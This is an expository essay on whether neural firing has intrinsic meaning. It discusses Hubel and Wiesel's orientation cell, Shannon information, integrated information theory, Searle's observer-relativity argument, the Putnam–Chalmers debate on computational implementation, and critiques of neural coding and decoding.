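# Intrinsic and extrinsic accounts of the meaning of neural activity

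## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Nerve cells signal by firing, which means sending brief electrical pulses to other cells. Neuroscientists have become good at working out from the firing what an animal is seeing or is about to do. But they and philosophers disagree about whether the firing has a meaning of its own, which the scientist reads, or whether the scientist supplies the meaning. Those who think the firing has its own meaning also disagree about where that meaning comes from. It might come from the animal's surroundings, its evolutionary past or the computations in its brain. According to integrated information theory (IIT), a theory of consciousness proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, the meaning lies in how the parts of a brain act on one another.

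One cell in a cat's visual cortex illustrates the dispute. Hubel's Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978* (1981), describes how he and Torsten Wiesel found it in 1958. The cat was anaesthetised and paralysed, and an electrode in its cortex let them hear the cell over a loudspeaker while they projected spots onto the retina. For three or four hours they got nowhere. Then, as they slid in a piece of glass with a black dot on it, the cell went off "like a machine gun". It was responding to the faint, straight shadow cast by the edge of the glass, not to the dot, and it responded only when that line lay within a narrow range of orientations.

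Hubel and Wiesel went on to find many such cells. The type they named "simple" does not react to diffuse light or to a line at right angles to the preferred one. Hubel sketched a circuit that would produce this behaviour, in which the cell receives input from a set of earlier cells that each respond to a small spot of light, and the spots lie along a straight line. The discovery helped to establish the picture of the visual cortex as an orderly map of the world, according to *Wider Than the Sky*, a 2025 paper that proposes an alternative.

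The most natural reading of the burst of firing is "a dark line, tilted like this, in this part of the visual field", but it could also have meant "the edge of an object" or "the shadow of a glass slide", which is what was actually there. It is also unclear to whom it meant any of these things. Hubel and Wiesel came to interpret it as a line, though the cell had presumably been just as selective during the hours they spent thinking about dots. The cat was under anaesthetic and presumably saw nothing. Hubel writes that the line was "what the cell wanted". Nobody takes this literally, but it is hard to say what literal claim should replace it.

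### Content and the state that carries it

The burst is a physical event, with a place in the cortex, a starting time and a rate in pulses per second. Its content, if it has any, is what it is about or means. Content and its physical carrier can vary separately. "The battery is flat" means the same thing on paper and on a screen, and a French sentence can mean it too. Conversely, an identical burst in a cell that took its input from the ear would presumably have a different content, or none.

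Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. The word has little to do with intending; Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives "aboutness" as the closest synonym. Intentionality has been a puzzle since Franz Brentano brought it into modern philosophy in 1874, because it does not behave like an ordinary relation between two things. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, if Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both of them must exist, but one can admire Sherlock Holmes, who does not exist. Anyone who thinks that a brain state is simply about whatever causes it therefore needs to explain how people can also think about things that are absent, fictional or impossible.

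Phenomenal consciousness seems to be a different property. A state is phenomenally conscious if, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be in it, as when a pain hurts or red looks a certain way. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes this from access consciousness, which a state has when its content is available for reasoning and for controlling speech and action. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers who think minds are real would say that solving the problem of intentionality would not by itself solve the problem of consciousness. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi (2024) reject this separation in *Shannon information and integrated information*, writing that in IIT "the feeling is the meaning".

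The two properties give the phrase "meaning to the brain" a weak reading, that some part of the brain uses the signal, and a strong one, that the animal experiences the signal's content. Circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem monitor and correct blood pressure, so the body uses their signals, but as Zaeemzadeh and Tononi point out, this happens without any feeling. The accounts differ on whether such signals have content that nobody experiences or no content at all.

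A further distinction concerns where content comes from. *Intentionality as the mark of the mental*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, draws it in the usual way. The sentences in a book have derived intentionality, which they owe to the minds of the author and the reader, whereas the thoughts in those minds have original intentionality. The distinction is meant to avoid an infinite regress, since if a thought also needed an interpreter, the interpreter's thoughts would need another. Daniel Dennett nevertheless rejects any sharp line between the two, arguing that natural selection produced our supposedly original intentionality too.

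Is the burst in the cat's cortex more like the thought or more like the printed word? Zaeemzadeh and Tononi warn against assuming it is like the thought. They note that we can tell the time of day from a tree's shadow, but that doesn't mean the shadow encodes time for the tree. They are right that an outsider's ability to decode something doesn't prove that it means anything to its owner. But a tree does nothing with its shadow, while the rest of a waking cat's brain does a great deal with the output of its visual cortex. The comparison leaves open whether that use is enough to give the output a meaning.

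### What Shannon information measures

Neuroscientists often say that a neuron "carries information" about a stimulus. In the technical sense of "information", this does not explain what the neuron's activity means, though it can sound as if it does. That sense goes back to Shannon (1948), *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, a paper on the engineering of telegraphs, telephones and television, and it treats information as a reduction in uncertainty. If a source produces outcomes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty about the next outcome, called entropy, is the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the outcomes, in bits. The information that one variable carries about another is the amount by which knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second.

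Suppose an experimenter shows a cat either a vertical or a horizontal edge, each on half of the trials, in random order. Before looking at the neuron, an observer faces an uncertainty of

½ × log₂ 2 + ½ × log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

Suppose also that the neuron fires on 90% of the vertical trials and stays quiet on 90% of the horizontal ones. If it fires, the edge was vertical with probability 0.9; if it stays quiet, the edge was horizontal with the same probability. Either way the remaining uncertainty is

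0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits,

and so the neuron carries 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits per trial. MacKay (2003), in a textbook on information theory, arrives at the same figure for a faulty disk drive that flips one binary digit in ten.

A neuron that is right 90% of the time does not carry 0.9 bits. Shannon gave the example of a channel that sends 1,000 binary symbols a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. It transmits 919 bits a second, not 990, because the recipient does not know which symbols are wrong. If the noise is so bad that the output has nothing to do with the input, half the symbols are still right by chance, as they would be if the recipient tossed a coin, but the channel transmits nothing.

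If the two stimuli swap names, so that "vertical" stands for the horizontal edge and "horizontal" for the vertical one, the probabilities in the calculation stay the same and the neuron still carries 0.53 bits. A neuron that was wrong 90% of the time would also carry 0.53 bits, because an observer could take each response to mean the opposite. So would a neuron that distinguished food from no food with the same reliability. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi make the general point that the measure gives the number of bits that can get through but does not specify which bits they are or what they mean.

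The measure differs from aboutness in other ways. It is symmetrical, so the edge carries as much information about the neuron as the neuron does about the edge, though nobody thinks the edge is about the neuron. It describes a whole series of trials, whereas the question about the cat concerned one burst. It also depends on how often each stimulus appears, which the experimenter chooses in a laboratory. If vertical edges appeared on only one trial in ten, the same neuron, just as reliable, would carry about 0.21 bits.

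Shannon's theory of communication sets meaning aside from the start. He wrote that messages often have meaning, in that they refer to or are correlated with physical or conceptual entities, but that this is "irrelevant to the engineering problem" of reproducing at one place a message selected at another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* shows how much this leaves out with the example of a "yes" that was as likely as a "no". The answer conveys one bit whether the question was about a car's lights or a proposal of marriage.

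Zaeemzadeh and Tononi credit Shannon with recognising explicitly that the meaning of a symbol must come from outside, from whoever interprets it. Shannon does not claim this in his remark on meaning. He says that meaning is irrelevant to the engineer, and in passing describes it as reference to or correlation with things, which is closer to the correspondence view of meaning than to the view that meaning needs an interpreter. Weaver adds, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, a commentary on Shannon's theory, that the engineering may still be relevant to meaning. For example, a neuron whose firing had no statistical connection with edges would be a poor candidate for representing them.

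### Three senses of "intrinsic"

Much of the argument about neural meaning turns on whether it is "intrinsic", and the word covers at least three different properties.

A thing is observer-independent if it does not need an outside mind to assign or interpret it. The value of a banknote is not observer-independent, because without people who accept it the note is only paper. A thing is internally fixed if what is inside the system fully determines it, so that an exact duplicate of the system would share it whatever the duplicate's surroundings or history. A content is present to the subject if the system whose state has that content consciously experiences it.

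One of these can hold without the others. Hearts had the function of pumping blood long before anyone understood circulation, so the function looks observer-independent. But on the account that most defenders of function-based theories of meaning accept, an organ's function is whatever past selection favoured it for doing. A heart that formed by accident yesterday, molecule for molecule identical to an ordinary one, would pump blood without having the function of pumping it, so on this account the function is not internally fixed. Nor is the function present to any subject, and a heart is not about anything, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intentionality.

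The philosopher John Searle would object to this example. *Screwdriver Philosophy; Searle's analysis of technical functions* quotes his claim that functions are "never intrinsic but are always observer relative". The distinction does not depend on hearts, however. A fingerprint on a glass is the print of a particular finger because that finger pressed there, whether or not anyone looks at it. A rubber stamp could leave exactly the same ridges, but they would not be that finger's print because they would have a different history.

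A content can also be present to the subject without being internally fixed, at least on one widely held view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Ava, who believes that Lionel Jospin, a former French prime minister, is a Socialist. On the orthodox account, she could not have had this thought if Jospin had never existed. The thought may be conscious, but something outside her head helps determine its content. Not everyone accepts this. Edmund Husserl, a student of Brentano's, held that a mental act is directed at something whether or not a real target exists. On his view, at least the directedness of Ava's thought would be internal to her.

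If the meaning of neural activity is fixed entirely within the brain, it is also observer-independent, because it depends on nothing outside the brain, including an interpreter. The reverse does not hold, so showing that the meaning does not depend on a scientist's interpretation does not show that it lies wholly within the brain, let alone that the animal feels it.

IIT claims all of these properties for meaning. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi imagine a woman, Alice, who sees her house on fire and worries about her cat. They write that the meaning of her experience exists for her, is not relative to any outside observer, and is there "here and now", regardless of her environment or what her brain did before. They allow that evolution and learning shaped the connections in Alice's brain, but regard this history as no part of what her experience now means. They treat meaning that comes from codes,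 functions or computations as extrinsic, and therefore as relative to observers. This conflates being extrinsic with being relative to observers. Someone who locates meaning in evolutionary history denies that it is internally fixed, but can still hold that it does not depend on observers.

There are four competing accounts of what the burst in Hubel and Wiesel's cat meant. On the correspondence view, it meant a line at a certain angle because bursts in that cell reliably accompany such lines. On the view from biological function, it meant whatever selection or learning had shaped the cell to signal, even if the signal was wrong on this occasion. On the computational view, its meaning was the role such bursts play in the processing that leads from the retina to the cat's behaviour. On IIT's view, meaning belongs to the whole structure of causes and effects that a conscious brain has on itself.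 The burst would therefore have meant little or nothing to a deeply anaesthetised cat, no matter how much the experimenters learned from it.

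## Whether information exists only relative to an observer

In Zaeemzadeh and Tononi's example, the tree's shadow gives the time only to an observer who can read it. Searle thought that all information outside conscious minds depends on an observer in this way, and that no theory built on information could therefore explain consciousness. If he was right, IIT fails at the outset, and any attempt to explain what neural firing means to a brain in terms of the information in that firing also faces a serious problem.

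He put the argument compactly in The New York Review of Books in 2013. With its steps numbered, it runs:

1. Either a conscious experience carries the information, as when Searle thinks that Obama is president, or a conscious observer attributes it to something that is not conscious, as when Searle attributes information to his computer.
2. In the first case, the information presupposes the consciousness of the person having the experience.
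3. In the second case, it presupposes the consciousness of the observer.
4. Nothing that presupposes consciousness can explain consciousness.
5. So information cannot explain consciousness.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and most of the dispute is about the first premise. That premise allows only two possibilities, so Searle needs to rule out a third, in which a physical system contains information that no experience carries and nobody attributes to the system.

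The premise that information exists only relative to an observer relies on a distinction between observer-independent things, such as mountains and tectonic plates, and observer-relative ones, such as marriage and money. The examples are Searle's, quoted in the blog post *consciousness, information theory, and brain bugs* (2013). Consciousness is subjective, because a pain exists only as somebody's pain, but it is also observer-independent, because the pain does not need a second person to interpret it as one. If information is observer-relative, like money, it is the wrong kind of thing for consciousness to be made of.

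### The exchange with Koch and Tononi

In January 2013, Searle published a review of *Consciousness: Confessions of a Romantic Reductionist*, a book by the neuroscientist Christof Koch that defends IIT. Searle wrote that the mercury in a thermometer knows nothing about temperature; it expands and contracts, and we use this to gain information. He also accused the theory of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere, and objected that consciousness cannot spread over the universe "like a thin veneer of jam". He argued that consciousness comes in units, and that a theory has to specify where one ends and the next begins.

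Koch and Tononi replied in March that IIT had the same starting point as Searle. They agreed that consciousness is observer-independent. They also agreed that Shannon information is always observer-relative, because the meaning of a signal depends on the observer. For this reason, they wrote, IIT uses a different notion, integrated information, which consists of "differences that make a difference" to the system itself. Tononi draws the same contrast in his slides *From Phenomenology to Mechanisms, and Back*. Extrinsic information concerns how an observer can decode a channel's inputs from its outputs, whereas intrinsic information concerns how a set of mechanisms in its present state constrains its own past and future states.

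A digital camera illustrates the contrast between intrinsic and extrinsic information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* explains that the camera's light sensors do not affect one another, whereas neurons in the brain do. The picture informs whoever looks at it, but the sensor array as a whole has no effect on itself and has no integrated information. Koch and Tononi have argued that only local maxima of integrated information are conscious, so you and I are each conscious, but the United States does not have a further consciousness of its own.

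In a reply printed below their letter, Searle argued that integrated information is also observer-relative. Koch's book had attributed it to smartphones, personal computers and even protons, and Searle held that the information in all of these depends on an observer. He also quoted Koch's statement that the entire cosmos is "suffused with sentience", which is hard to reconcile with the letter's claim to reject indiscriminate panpsychism.

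Searle's case was weaker on information. Koch and Tononi had offered a candidate for the missing third possibility, and Searle classified it as observer-relative without saying what was wrong with their definition. By his own standards, whether one thing makes a difference to another seems to be as independent of observers as the existence of a mountain, since one tectonic plate pushes up another whether or not anyone observes it.

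Koch and Tononi also did not need to concede that Shannon information depends on an observer. Shannon's measure does not describe meaning, but neither does mass, and mass does not depend on an observer. How often a particular neuron fires for each edge in a particular series is a matter of fact. Someone has to choose which two variables to compare, but the relationship between them does not depend on that choice, just as the distance between two towns does not depend on someone choosing to measure it.

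### One bit in a photodiode

In his answer, Searle particularly criticised Tononi's claim in a 2008 paper that even a binary photodiode, a simple light-sensitive component, "enjoys exactly 1 bit of consciousness".

A two-part model of a photodiode shows how IIT can arrive at a figure of 1 bit. The model has a sensor and a detector, and the detector is on exactly when the sensor was on a moment earlier. Each part can be on or off, so the pair has four possible earlier states. IIT treats these as equally likely, which a critic might question, so the initial uncertainty is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the detector is on now, the sensor must have been on, but the detector itself could have been on or off. Two possible earlier states remain, with an uncertainty of log₂ 2, or 1 bit, so the present state has removed 1 bit of uncertainty about the past. If the wire between the parts is cut, the detector's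 state no longer rules out any earlier state of the sensor, so it provides no information about the past.

Searle says that this information exists only relative to a conscious observer "who knows what it does". That is plausible if the information is that there is light in the room, because a sensor that responded to heat could drive the detector in the same way, and nothing in the two parts would reveal the difference. It is much less plausible if the information is only that the sensor was on, because the sensor turned the detector on regardless of what any observer thinks.

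That does not make the photodiode conscious, and Searle also calls the idea that it is conscious a *reductio ad absurdum* of any theory that implies it. This separate objection relies on our confidence that photodiodes feel nothing. Later versions of IIT weaken it slightly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a system in which signals travel in only one direction has no integrated information, so the model above would now score zero. But two parts that act on each other can still score above zero, and the encyclopedia still uses a photodiode with two elements that communicate with each other as the simplest possible example of consciousness.

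Searle's "deepest objection" applies even if Koch and Tononi can define integrated information without reference to an observer, so that a system's physics alone settles what information it has. He asks why such a system should feel anything. According to the encyclopedia, his answer largely repeats the original review, but the encyclopedia's summary of his case covers only observers and panpsychism and omits this objection. Koch and Tononi's definition does not answer the objection, because many observer-independent properties, such as mass and charge, give no reason to expect feeling. IIT needs a further argument for why cause-and-effect structure should be different.

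### A wall that runs a word processor

Searle had long used the same premise against cognitive science, which often explains perception and thought as information processing. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) argues that computation, too, is something we assign to physical objects rather than find in them. He denies that the symbols exist without an observer, whereas in his better-known Chinese room argument he accepts that a computer manipulates symbols but denies that this amounts to understanding them.

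Searle starts from the fact that a computer can be made of almost anything. Engineers may let 4 volts stand for one binary digit and 7 volts for the other, but they could also use water pipes, or cats, mice and cheese. Carburettors can be made of different metals too, but not out of pigeons, because a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect. Searle says a computer only needs states that someone can treat as 0s and 1s, so it is hard to see what would fail to be a computer. The wall behind him contains so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the structure of WordStar, a word-processing program of the time. He concludes that, on the textbook definition of computation, the wall is running WordStar, and a big enough wall is running whatever program the brain runs.

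The vision scientist David Marr described seeing as a process that begins with a two-dimensional array on the retina and ends with a three-dimensional description of the world. The philosopher John Searle asks who reads the description. We could equally describe a nail as computing how far to travel into a plank from the force of the hammer and the density of the wood, and he thinks that neither the nail nor the visual system really computes anything.

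### Putnam's proof

Searle asserted that the wall contains the right pattern. Hilary Putnam, the philosopher who first proposed that mental states are states of an abstract machine and later gave the idea up, had already tried to prove something similar in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. His theorem says that every ordinary open system, meaning one that its surroundings can affect, implements every finite automaton. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the construction, which goes like this for a rock between 12:00 and 12:07:

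1. Divide the period into seven one-minute intervals.
2. Radiation from natural clocks keeps changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same total physical state twice. Collect all the states it passes through in the first minute and call the collection s₁, and do the same for the other minutes, up to s₇. No two collections overlap.
3. Choose an automaton, say one that alternates between two states, A and B. Over seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
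4. Define a physical state *a*, which the rock is in whenever it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and a physical state *b*, which it is in whenever it is in s₂, s₄ or s₆.
5. Let *a* stand for A and *b* for B. The rock has gone through *abababa*, exactly as the automaton requires.

A different automaton only needs a different grouping in the fourth step. The proof covers automata without input, though Putnam has a weaker version for automata that take input.

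If running the right program is enough for having a mind, then the rock has a mind. The paper *computation implementation cognition* draws the stranger consequence that a single human brain would implement infinitely many organisations, each constituting a different mind.

### What Chalmers's reply rescues

The grouping in the fourth step looks contrived, but it is difficult to say objectively which groupings are natural, so Chalmers objects instead that Putnam has matched only one run of the automaton. To implement a machine, a system must also satisfy counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen in circumstances that do not arise. Whenever the rock is in *a*, however it got there, it must go on to *b*. Putnam's rock fails this test because a slight change in its surroundings at 12:03 could have sent it into a different state. It also fails for any states that the automaton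 has but did not visit. If C leads to D and D to C under the automaton's rules, something in the rock must make it true that it would have gone from C to D had it been in C.

Chalmers shows that a rock can still pass this test if it contains a clock (a part that reliably ticks through a sequence of states) and a dial (a part that stays in whatever position it is put). Suppose successive ticks count as A, B, A, B when the dial is at 1, and as C, D, C, D when it is at 2. All the counterfactuals are then true, including those about C and D, even though the dial never moves from 1. Marks on a rock can serve as a dial, and clocks are common in nature, so something close to Putnam's theorem still holds.

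Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. A clock and dial cannot implement an automaton with inputs, because the clock ticks on regardless of what comes in. But a system with a dial and a record of all its inputs can. For example, suppose one machine outputs zero whatever number it receives, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. With a dial and an input record, the first machine would implement the second by the same definition. Any two people who behaved alike would then count as mentally alike, provided they carried dials and video cameras to record their inputs.

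His solution is to require that the automaton's states have parts. In this "combinatorial state automaton", as he calls it, each part of the state corresponds to a separate region of the physical system, and the rules specify how each part's next value depends on the values of the others. The physical regions must obey those rules for every combination of values, including those that never occur. A rock has no chance of doing this by accident. A fake implementation could still do it if every region recorded the system's entire previous state, but with only three regions the system would triple in size at each step, reaching about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps.

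Chalmers admits that the definition is imperfect, since these absurdly large fakes remain logically possible. It may also be too strict in requiring separate regions, because ordinary computers move the contents of their memory around. Even so, he makes a good case that implementing a complex computation is an objective matter, and that Searle's wall almost certainly does not run WordStar. The reply does not show that computation suffices for a mind, which Chalmers calls the harder half of the story. It also leaves a system with more than one computational description, since a brain will implement many automata at once, at different levels of detail. An automaton's rules specify which states lead to which, but not what any state is about.

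Searle can also say that the reply misses his main point. In 1990 he granted that a tighter definition of computation, such as one requiring causal relations between program states, could probably stop everything from counting as a computer. He also allowed that we could find a pattern in the brain that matches a program, but he maintained that computation would still be observer-relative. We might find chair-shaped objects in nature, he says, but they would not function as chairs until somebody used them that way.

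The disagreement is partly over the word "computation". Computation needs a user if the word means somebody's use of symbols for some purpose, but not if it means the kind of causal organisation that Chalmers describes. A theorist of vision could explain a good deal with that kind of organisation alone.

A more troubling objection is that counterfactuals may not affect what a system feels. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) relies on a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton running a program, meaning the sequence of states the automaton goes through. If what a system feels depends only on what actually happens in it, the trace may be all that matters, and a rock could then feel whatever the automaton feels. Chalmers mentions a related worry from the philosopher Tim Maudlin. Blocking a connection in a part of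 the system that is idle at the moment makes a true counterfactual false, but Maudlin thought it would not change the experience. Chalmers leaves the problem for another occasion. IIT faces it too, since it holds that a silent neuron that could have fired contributes to an experience, while a silent neuron that someone has disabled does not.

### Information as causal influence

In IIT, the phrase "difference that makes a difference" still needs a precise meaning. Lombardi and López (2018), in *What Does ‘Information’ Mean in Integrated Information Theory?*, propose a causal one, taken from the interventionist account of causation. On that account, X causes Y if, roughly, some possible manipulation of X would change Y while other relevant conditions stay fixed.

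Their example is a transmitter that broadcasts to two television sets. What appears on one set is an excellent guide to what appears on the other, so by a statistical measure they share a lot of information. But switching off the first set does nothing to the second, while switching off the transmitter affects both. On their view, information passes from the transmitter to each set but not between the sets. Similarly, two cells in a cat's cortex might fire together because one drives the other or because the same visual edge drives both, and an experimenter who only recorded from them might be unable to tell which.

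The proposal fits what IIT's proponents do. They require the theory's quantities to be worked out by perturbing a system into all its possible states, because watching it is not enough. Lombardi and López answer that an intervention from outside reveals a causal link that was already inside the system, so the need for someone to do the perturbing does not make the information relative to an observer. This seems right, since an engine depends on its spark plugs whether or not a mechanic pulls one out to see if the engine stops.

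They stop short of identifying information with causation, although IIT's own 2014 formulation equates the two. They say that one of the terms would then be superfluous, and the theory might as well be called "integrated causation theory". The new name would not weaken the reply to Searle, though, because he accepts that brains have causal powers and has always maintained that these explain consciousness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore suggests that he might have had reason to welcome IIT.

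Searle's first premise is true only of information that depends on a convention or a reader, such as the words in a book, the degrees marked on a thermometer or the rule that 7 volts stands for 1. The mercury's height depends statistically on the temperature whether or not anyone observes it, and Searle describes this dependence himself when he says that the mercury expands and contracts. Causal influence does not need an observer either, and nor, if Chalmers is right, does the organisation that makes something an implementation of a complex program. If Searle replied that none of these is information because none of them means anything to anyone, his premise would be about meaning. It would then give no reason to reject a theory that uses the word "information" for causal influence and argues separately that meaning comes from it.

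IIT does need that separate argument. The detector in the photodiode constrains the past of the sensor, but we would not ordinarily say that it is *about* the sensor. Lombardi and López observe that IIT uses "meaning" for the causal role of a mechanism within its own system, whereas meaning in the traditional sense depends at least partly on something external that a word refers to. For the cell in Hubel and Wiesel's cat, the obvious external thing is the edge.

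## Meaning as correspondence between brain and environment

Much laboratory work relies on something like the correspondence view, that the burst is about the edge because such bursts reliably occur when an edge is present. An experimenter shows an animal lines at many angles, counts the pulses that follow each one and plots the average count against the angle. For a cell like Hubel and Wiesel's, this plot, called a tuning curve, peaks at one orientation and falls on either side. A decoder is a statistical procedure that does the reverse, estimating from the firing of one or more cells which line was on the screen. If its estimates on new trials are better than chance, researchers commonly conclude that the brain "represents" orientation.

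The decoder's success is not enough to support that conclusion. Brette (2019), in *Neural coding*, gives the example of the heart, whose cells also fire electrical pulses, and fire them faster when the animal runs. An experimenter could draw a tuning curve for running speed and decode the speed fairly well, yet few people would say that the heart represents it. The heart seems to be like the tree whose shadow can be used to tell the time. According to *What are we talking about?*, an article in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, some researchers do use "representation" to mean a simple correlation. In that sense the heart and the tree both represent something, but that doesn't establish whether the firing means anything to the animal.

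### How much a decoder can find

Decoders can extract a lot of information from brain activity, even in unexpected regions. Nakai and Nishimoto (2022), in *Representations and decodability of diverse cognitive functions*, analysed functional MRI scans, which track changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity. Six people each performed 103 short tasks over three days, including recalling a face, doing hard sums, imagining the future and rating unpleasant pictures. Each person completed 18 scanning runs, 12 for training the decoders and 6 for testing them. Nakai and Nishimoto built separate decoders for the cerebral cortex, the cerebellum (a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, best known for coordinating movement) and a group of deeper structures, including the hippocampus, amygdala and thalamus.

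They described every task by its association with 715 terms from earlier brain-imaging research, such as "working memory" and "pain", so that they could test each decoder on tasks left out of its training. They trained a decoder to estimate these associations from brain activity using 80% of the tasks. For each remaining task, they compared the correct task with each of the other 102 in turn and checked which one the estimate fitted better. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

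| Part of the brain | Voxels per person | Mean accuracy | Tasks decoded above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebral cortex | 53,345–66,695 | 0.952 | 99.5% |
| Cerebellum | 12,505–15,262 | 0.918 | 97.1% |
| Deeper structures | 5,384–6,622 | 0.856 | 92.7% |

A voxel is a small cube of scanned tissue, here two millimetres across. When the researchers removed the voxels whose activity followed the sights, sounds and button presses in the tasks, the accuracies barely changed, at 0.950, 0.915 and 0.856. The decoders were therefore not just distinguishing tasks with pictures from tasks with sounds. But an accuracy of 0.952 when comparing two tasks at a time still means that, on average, about five of the 102 wrong tasks would fit the estimate better than the right one.

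The result seems to hold beyond these six people. *Widespread, perception-related information in the human brain scales with levels of consciousness* reports decoding tasks across different people, and decoding from the cerebellum and deeper structures was only slightly worse than from the cortex.

Nakai and Nishimoto conclude that all three parts of the brain have abstract representations of cognitive functions. Zaeemzadeh and Tononi draw almost the opposite conclusion from how decodable the cerebellum is. They point out that it has about four times as many neurons as the cortex, yet a person can lose all of it without much change in what they experience. On their view, cerebellar activity has no meaning, even if scientists can decode information from it.

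The decoding results do not refute these accounts. The cerebellum receives signals from the cortex, so traces of cortical activity would appear in it even if they meant nothing there. But people who lose their cerebellum become clumsy, so their bodies had been using its activity. Cerebellar activity can therefore be decodable and useful without contributing much to experience, and decoding cannot show whether it also has content.

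### Brette's case against neural codes

Romain Brette, a neuroscientist who works on hearing, thinks the idea of a neural code is misleading. *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (Brette, 2018) makes three criticisms of the idea and drew 27 published commentaries. Brette responded to the commentaries in *Neural coding*.

One criticism is that a neural "code" depends on details of the experiment that the firing does not carry. Suppose a cell fires 40 pulses a second for a bold vertical line, and 20 for either a faint vertical line or a bold line tilted slightly to the right. An experimenter who chose the contrast can tell which line produced a rate of 20, but the rest of the brain cannot tell from that cell alone. The code also depends on the animal's task, which changes tuning curves in the primary visual cortex.

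Two of the commentators, Lehky and Sereno, suggest looking at many cells together. Suppose a second cell responds best to the tilted line, and fires at 20 when the first fires at 40 for the bold vertical one. If the vertical line becomes faint, the rates fall to 20 and 10, but the first cell still fires twice as fast as the second. For the bold tilted line, the rates might be 20 and 40. The first cell fires at 20 in both of these cases, but the two rates together distinguish them. Brette replies that there is no qualitative difference between single cells and populations. I think that is wrong about contrast, or at least beside the point, because the population does remove the ambiguity. Changes of task are harder to deal with, because the responses of the cells that receive the signal would have to depend on the task as well.

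Brette's second criticism is that a code carries information only by reference to things whose meaning somebody already knows. Experimenters know that a burst goes with a vertical line because they can see both the recording and the screen. The cells that receive the burst cannot also see the screen. Mirski and Bickhard, who agree with Brette, argue that an interpreter of the code would already need to represent the line, the burst and the relationship between them, which is the ability the code was supposed to explain. Brette thinks perceptual systems must instead build information from the relations between sensory signals and the animal's own actions.

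The best reply comes from de Wit and colleagues, who agree that neuroscientists pay too much attention to what an experimenter can decode and propose asking what the brain can decode. Brette objects that the brain does not literally decode anything, because nothing in it turns pulses back into degrees of tilt. He is right about the word, but the proposal can be restated as the causal question of whether other cells, and eventually the animal's muscles, behave differently because this cell fired. Answering that question does not require anything in the brain to know what the burst stands for. But it also does not explain why the burst would be about the line, rather than just being an effect of the line that has further effects.

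In a different defence, Gallistel argues that an animal that navigates by the sun must subtract the sun's current direction from its desired compass course, so its brain must encode both angles. Brette answers that the behaviour shows only that the animal acts *as if* it did the subtraction. This seems fair, because the behaviour shows that something in the animal varies with the sun's position, but not that any particular neuron's firing rate stands for an angle.

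An example from hearing research shows how badly the search for neural codes can go wrong. Mammals locate high-pitched sounds largely by the difference in loudness between the two ears. For decades, researchers believed that certain brainstem neurons encoded this difference in their firing rates. According to Brette, recordings published in 2018 revealed that the firing rates that fit this theory came from local interneurons, which experimenters had recorded by mistake. They had missed the principal neurons, which send signals to other areas, because those neurons fire only briefly in response to sounds from one side.

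The third criticism is that the coding picture gets the brain's causal organisation wrong. Brains have loops everywhere, and an animal's movements change what it senses next, whereas the coding picture runs one way, from the world to a code, through later stages that transform it, to behaviour. Barack and Jaegle reply that each pair of elements could stand in a simple encoding relationship even if the whole system is circular. Brette answers with the example of three gears, each meshed with the other two. Any two would turn, but all three together are locked, which studying them in pairs would not reveal.

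His other example is an office with twelve employees and ten parking spaces. Any one employee can get a space by arriving earlier, so an experimenter who studied employees one at a time would conclude that early arrival solves the parking problem. But if everyone arrived earlier, two people would still have nowhere to park.

These are good reasons not to expect a list of neural codes to explain how a brain works, but weaker reasons to deny that brain states correspond to things outside the brain. A thermostat is in a loop with the room it heats, but the bend in its metal strip still corresponds to the temperature, and the heating depends on that bend. Brette does not reject representation altogether. He points out that a cat can hear a click lasting a ten-thousandth of a second and then turn its eyes towards the source, so its behaviour depends on the position of a sound that has already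 ended. He would explain this by processes that anticipate what will happen when the animal acts, and he concedes that this approach "opens more questions and conceptual challenges than it solves".

### What counts as evidence of representation

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, try to state what neuroscientists have been looking for all along. They divide the evidence that a neural response *r* represents a feature *s*, such as the orientation of a line, into four kinds. Three of them are statistical. If H is entropy, I is the information that two variables share, *n* is some other feature such as contrast, and a vertical bar means "given that we already know", then:

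- sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes;
- specificity = I(s; r) / H(r), the share of the variation in the response that the feature explains;
- invariance = 1 − I(n; r | s) / H(r | s), which is 1 if the other feature makes no further difference to the response once we know *s*.

When vertical and horizontal edges are equally common, the cell that was right on 90% of trials has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.53. If only one edge in ten is vertical, its sensitivity falls to 0.45 and its specificity to 0.31, even though the cell itself hasn't changed.

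A cell can also score 1 on one measure and 0 on another. For example, a noiseless cell might have four firing rates, one each for bold vertical, faint vertical, bold horizontal and faint horizontal lines, all equally common. Orientation has an entropy of 1 bit, the firing rate has an entropy of 2 bits, and they share 1 bit. The sensitivity to orientation is therefore 1, and a decoder would never get the orientation wrong. But the specificity is only 0.5, and the invariance to contrast is 0.

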